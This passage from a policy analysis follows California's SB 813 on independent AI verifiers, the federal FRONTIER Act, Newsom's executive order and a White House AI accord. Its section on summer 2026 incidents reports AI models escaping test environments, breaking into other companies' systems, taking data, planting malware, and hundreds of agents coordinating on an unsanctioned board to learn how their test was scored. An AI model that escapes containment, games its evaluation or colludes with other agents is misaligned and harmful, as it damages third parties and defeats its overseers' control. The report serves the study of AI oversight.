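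The analysis does not explain why the presumption was removed, and the argument it quotes from Fathom does not mention the presumption. CITED's coalition had asked for the whole liability shield to be removed, and the presumption had drawn a warning about court costs while offering developers little. These are plausible but undocumented reasons for dropping it. Freedman had told Cognitive Revolution that he was "very open" to adjusting the protection, as long as enough remained to draw companies into the scheme.

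TechNet now complained, reasonably, that the bill "lacks clear incentives", since a developer would have to open its systems to an IVO in return for a reputation benefit of unknown value. Removing the shield did not immediately win over the consumer groups. Consumer Attorneys, CITED and TechEquity were still listed as opponents in January, along with the Chamber and TechNet, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined them.

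Fathom compared IVOs with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the LEED label for green buildings. LEED is the closest of the three, since builders can choose to seek its certification. The accounting board writes standards but does not audit companies, and NIST is a federal agency.

The Senate passed the bill on January 27 by 31 votes to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

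### Two tiers of standards

In the Assembly, McNerney partnered with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee that would hear his bill. They announced in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, published by McNerney's office, that SB 813 would create voluntary safety standards. Her bill, AB 1405, would set up a registry of AI auditors. SB 813, as amended on June 16, would take effect only if AB 1405 became law.

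The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested a reason for building such a system in its analysis for July 1, 2026. Several California bills would have required independent AI audits, but none had become law with the requirement intact. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", with no full set of standards for the audits or the auditors. The committee took this to mean that the state first had to decide who could audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent.

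The June version had the commission write the standards, which the 2025 bill had left to each private certifier. A minimum compliance standard would test whether an AI system met existing California law. An advanced safety standard would test whether it went substantially further and achieved demonstrable safety results. For example, the law requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A minimum audit might check that the company had a protocol and followed it, while an advanced assessment might measure whether the protocol kept the risk to users low. The commission would also set the criteria for IVOs, the auditors qualified to judge the advanced tier. Outside experts could propose advanced standards to the commission.

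This was closer to the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield had described, with the public side deciding what counts as safe enough. But the commission was no longer separate from the industry. The January version of the bill had barred its members from working for AI developers, while the June version reserved two of the seven seats for representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The other five were for an academic, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, the head of the state accountancy board and the Attorney General.

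The Chamber doubted that any seven people could judge technical standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It said that established standards organizations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or rules, and whether the commission would have to follow the usual procedures for public comment and court review. The bill already required working groups with outside participants, and the Assembly committee suggested letting these groups draft the individual standards, adding staff, and adopting the final standards through the state's normal rulemaking process. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group supporting the bill, addressed a different concern, arguing that a standing commission could update standards before they became obsolete, which a statute could not. The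 process the Chamber described may be too slow for AI, but a small commission would still need specialists to do most of the work.

TechNet complained about a patchwork of state rules. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot program, and each state might define good practice differently. California was also negotiating separate audit requirements for companion chatbots. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* rejects the choice between "preemption and patchwork", meaning one federal law that overrides the states or many conflicting state laws. Fathom expects state markets to borrow from one another, and says a federal authority such as NIST could later set the outcomes and approve the IVOs. Unless and until that happens, the spread of Fathom's model might add to the patchwork. The California standards were voluntary, though, so a company could ignore them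 without breaking the law.

McNerney agreed to further amendments in response to the committee and others. The commission would align its work with existing audit standards where practicable and accept audits done for substantially similar requirements. After the advocacy group Encode objected to the governor's control over appointments, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee were each given one member to appoint. A practicing accountant would replace the head of the accountancy board on the commission.

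By July the groups that had fought the liability shield were no longer registered as opponents. TechNet and a regional business association opposed the bill outright, and the Chamber opposed it unless amended. Children Now and Oakland Privacy were among the bill's new supporters.

Another July amendment would make an audit done to the commission's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Consumer Attorneys had said in April 2025 that courts could already treat good standards in much the same way. In the case of the pedestrian, the developer could show the jury its audit, and the family could argue that the audit had missed the fault.

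## The California law and the federal proposals, June to December 2026

SB 813 was cut again before it passed, and the final version omits the AI commission and the two tiers of standards that were in the June text. The Senate approved it 37 to 0 on August 30, 2026, and Newsom signed it on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes.

### What California enacted

The law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which also oversees the state's Department of Technology. By January 1, 2028, the agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, according to the final text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is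 independent of the companies it assesses. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

An IVO may take payment from the company it is assessing, at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. An IVO could still be lenient with a client it hopes to keep, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat apparently were. The agency may add stricter criteria, which could include a limit on how much of an IVO's income comes from one developer.

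No developer has to hire an IVO, and nobody becomes liable just for failing to meet a standard under the law. A developer that gets an audit may be able to use it as evidence in court, because the law keeps the July wording that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit if the audit followed a standard identified under the law.

| | March 2025 bill | Law signed in September 2026 |
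|---|---|---|
| Who designates the private body | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
| What the state judges | The applicant's plan for reducing risk, its staff and its independence | The applicant's expertise, methods and independence |
| Who sets the standards | Each MRO, in its own plan | IVOs propose methods; the agency identifies standards with help from working groups |
| What a developer gains | A defense that defeats most injury and property damage claims | Evidence that a court can weigh |
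| Voluntary for developers | Yes | Yes |

Both versions are voluntary, but developers now have much less reason to volunteer. For example, the company whose chatbot answers questions about medicines could hire an IVO, which might discover that the chatbot sometimes recommends double doses. Under the law, the IVO has no certificate to withdraw and can't order a repair. If the company doesn't fix the fault and a patient is hurt, the patient can sue as usual. The company may cite the audit as evidence of care, but the patient's lawyer may be able to use it to show that the company knew about the fault. A company that expects bad findings might therefore prefer not to be audited.

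The law also leaves unclear which audits will count in court. It refers to standards "identified under this chapter", but the agency's listed duties mostly concern choosing IVOs. The standards appear in a provision on working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Until the agency settles which standards it has identified, a developer cannot know whether the audit it is paying for qualifies.

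The public may not learn much from the audits either. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found about any AI system. The March 2025 bill required annual reports on capabilities, risks and certification results. The enacted law also omits one of that bill's grounds for removing a certifier, that a system it had approved caused significant harm. The agency could restore that ground in its own procedures. If it does not, California will judge IVOs mainly by their credentials and conduct, whereas Hadfield's regulatory market depends on judging them by results.

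On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI auditors. It requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls meet state law, Xinhua reported. An earlier version, which the California Senate analyzed in 2025, would have let auditors enroll two years sooner and let the public report auditor misconduct.

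The two laws are easy to confuse. Under SB 813, the state designates an IVO for its ability to assess risk, and an IVO does not have to do compliance audits to register, but CIO Dive described these organizations as assessing compliance with state law. The difference between risk and compliance matters because a model can comply with every California statute and still be dangerous in ways the legislature did not foresee.

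The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. It gave up little by supporting SB 813, since the law does not require it to hire a verifier.

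### Congress and the other states

In 2025 Freedman had called federal legislation "unrealistic", which was part of why he started with the states. By June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had a discussion draft that would have required large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO. They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

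Fathom welcomed the July bill as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. It said the bill held both developers and verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government would license competing IVOs, let them improve their methods, and revoke a license if an IVO's work proved inadequate in practice. This is much closer to the regulatory market than California's law is, because the government sets the goal and holds the verifier accountable for reaching it.

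The goal is hard to measure, though. Clark and Hadfield's regulator for self-driving cars could show the government an accident rate, but a verifier of catastrophic risk might go ten years without a catastrophe through either good work or luck. The government would have to judge it on other evidence, such as near misses and dangerous flaws that somebody else found first. Fathom saw a related problem and asked for more ways to make companies close safety gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

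Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would leave stronger state laws in force, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Fathom praised the earlier version in July, so its praise is not a reliable guide to what IVOs would do under the new one. Congress has not passed either version.

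Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, while Ohio's HB 628 would make independent verification voluntary, as California does. Under a voluntary scheme, developers that are confident in their safety work can sign up and advertise the result, but those that expect to fail can stay away, so the companies that most need an outside check may never get one. Mandatory audits cover those companies too, but can lead to the box-ticking that Freedman complained about in 2025, especially if auditors can't look beyond the paperwork.

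### The summer's hacking incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment. They had used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found intrusions by its models that it had missed some months before. The models had got into the systems of three other companies because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. They took data from one company and left malware at another.

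In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, a Fortune essay, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about the break-ins only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required the companies to report them. They credited OpenAI and Anthropic for coming forward, but added that "a system that depends on voluntary transparency is not a safety system". They wanted Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, and expected licensed IVOs to create a profession outside the AI companies. Insurers could rely on that profession's findings to price risks they now have no trusted way to assess.

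The Anthropic incidents are the better evidence for this. An outside auditor with access to Anthropic's logs might have found break-ins that the company's staff had missed for months. The OpenAI case is less clear, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public itself. An auditor who visits once a year would probably not have stopped either company's models, but might have noticed that the test environments were poorly sealed.

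Outside investigators improved the public account of the OpenAI case. Freedman and Hadfield wrote that the models broke in to get the answers to their test. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

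The essay's comparisons with other industries support a stricter system than the one California was about to adopt. Freedman and Hadfield pointed out that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their clinical trials. In both industries a government agency makes the decision. Their third example, the audit of a public company's accounts, is closer to verification by an IVO because a private firm does the work and the client pays for it. The law requires the checks in all three industries, whereas SB 813 lets an AI company decline to be checked.

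### From a voluntary law to a mandatory plan

Newsom was soon considering compulsory checks too. On September 18, nine days after he signed SB 813, he issued an executive order that cited the hacking incidents and apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) makes the IVO criteria due eight months earlier, on May 1, 2027. The agency must also take the first steps toward the auditor registry by December 1, 2027, more than a year before AB 1405 requires the registry to open.

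The order also gave the agency until November 16 to advise on changing the state's AI safety laws. Newsom asked whether California could feasibly do the following:

- make large frontier developers host IVOs inside their labs for periodic audits and evaluations
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that frontier developers already have to file
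- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing
- make developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model

The order itself imposed no new duties on developers. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch.

The state responded with a report on November 18. The report recommends that California set baseline safety standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

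This plan reverses two features of SB 813. Verification would be compulsory, and the state would decide what a safe developer has to do, while the IVO would only check whether the developer had done it. The second change answers an old objection to Freedman's proposal, that private certifiers would be making public decisions about acceptable risk. It also makes the scheme less flexible. If the baseline standards are detailed, the state will have to keep rewriting them as the technology changes, a job Freedman had hoped to leave to the IVOs.

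Freedman was still delighted with the report, which he called "a full-throated endorsement of IVOs as the way to mitigate catastrophic risk" in comments collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). He now wanted state and federal governments to "mandate that IVOs measure and address risk", although in July 2025 he had defended starting with a voluntary scheme. The change is reasonable after the summer's incidents, and it brings him closer to Clark and Hadfield, who never wanted private regulation of AI to be entirely optional. The report's endorsement is less independent than it sounds. Hadfield, whom Freedman congratulated in the same comment, is affiliated with Fathom and was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

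The governor's office chose which comments to publish, so they are nearly all favorable, but some are informative. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agreed with the report that IVOs should begin by monitoring steps toward recursive self-improvement. That would be hard to do, because an evaluator can test a finished chatbot from outside but would have to see a company's internal research to judge how much of it the models were doing by themselves. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, said that the report called for mandatory embedded evaluators, which would help with that access.

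Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the report was excellent and pointed out that it left the legislature to decide who would select the IVOs and who would pay them. Bullock found the omission encouraging. Leaving these questions open avoids committing to a bad answer too early, but the experiment in Gujarat suggests that who selects and pays auditors may determine whether they report honestly.

The plan needs legislation. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature starting in January to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

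### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal safety controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of making these steps law later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a self-regulatory framework.

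The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in early December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. They have no deadline for finishing an audit.

Under this timetable an auditor may start work a month before the standards exist. The auditor could spend that month helping the company write them, but would then be checking its own work. Even with better timing, the company would still choose the auditor and write the standards. The accord includes the outside audit that Freedman and Hadfield argued for, but omits the government license and the public standard, which were supposed to make the auditor trustworthy.

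Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, similarly complained in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the serious risks, and customers could still mistake a favorable report for approval of the whole system. Desai wanted minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and outside review of the assessors' work.

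Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably benefit from rules that favored accredited firms. Its examples are still sound, and they also apply to California, where the agency has not yet written its criteria.

### Finding and paying the auditors

Freedman and Hadfield wrote that technical talent was not what was missing, and that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already had much of the expertise. But in 2025 Fathom had told California legislators that only a handful of organizations were probably qualified to become certifiers. Desai's essay suggests one reason for the shortage. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, and professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and evidence, but the whole job requires both skills.

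Demand for auditors may now grow faster than the supply. Six of the largest AI companies are supposed to hire an auditor by the end of December, and California may soon require verification at every stage of a model's development. A shortage would have one advantage, since an auditor with a waiting list has less to fear from losing a client. But scarce auditors may also rush their work, and competition between them, which Hadfield counts on to expose lax verifiers, would be weak.

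The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, proposed a new clearinghouse to deal with some of these problems. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), it objected that AI safety claims still rely on tests by the developers themselves or by vendors they select. The clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence.

Evaluators funded through a clearinghouse would have less reason to please the developer. The reform that worked in Gujarat included a common pool and random assignment. Somebody would still have to fund the clearinghouse, and if the AI companies did so voluntarily, they could threaten to stop.

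California could adopt part of this idea without a new law. The criteria due on May 1, 2027 could require an IVO to disclose its clients or limit its dependence on any one of them. But the agency probably could not stop developers from paying their IVOs directly, because SB 813 expressly allows them to.
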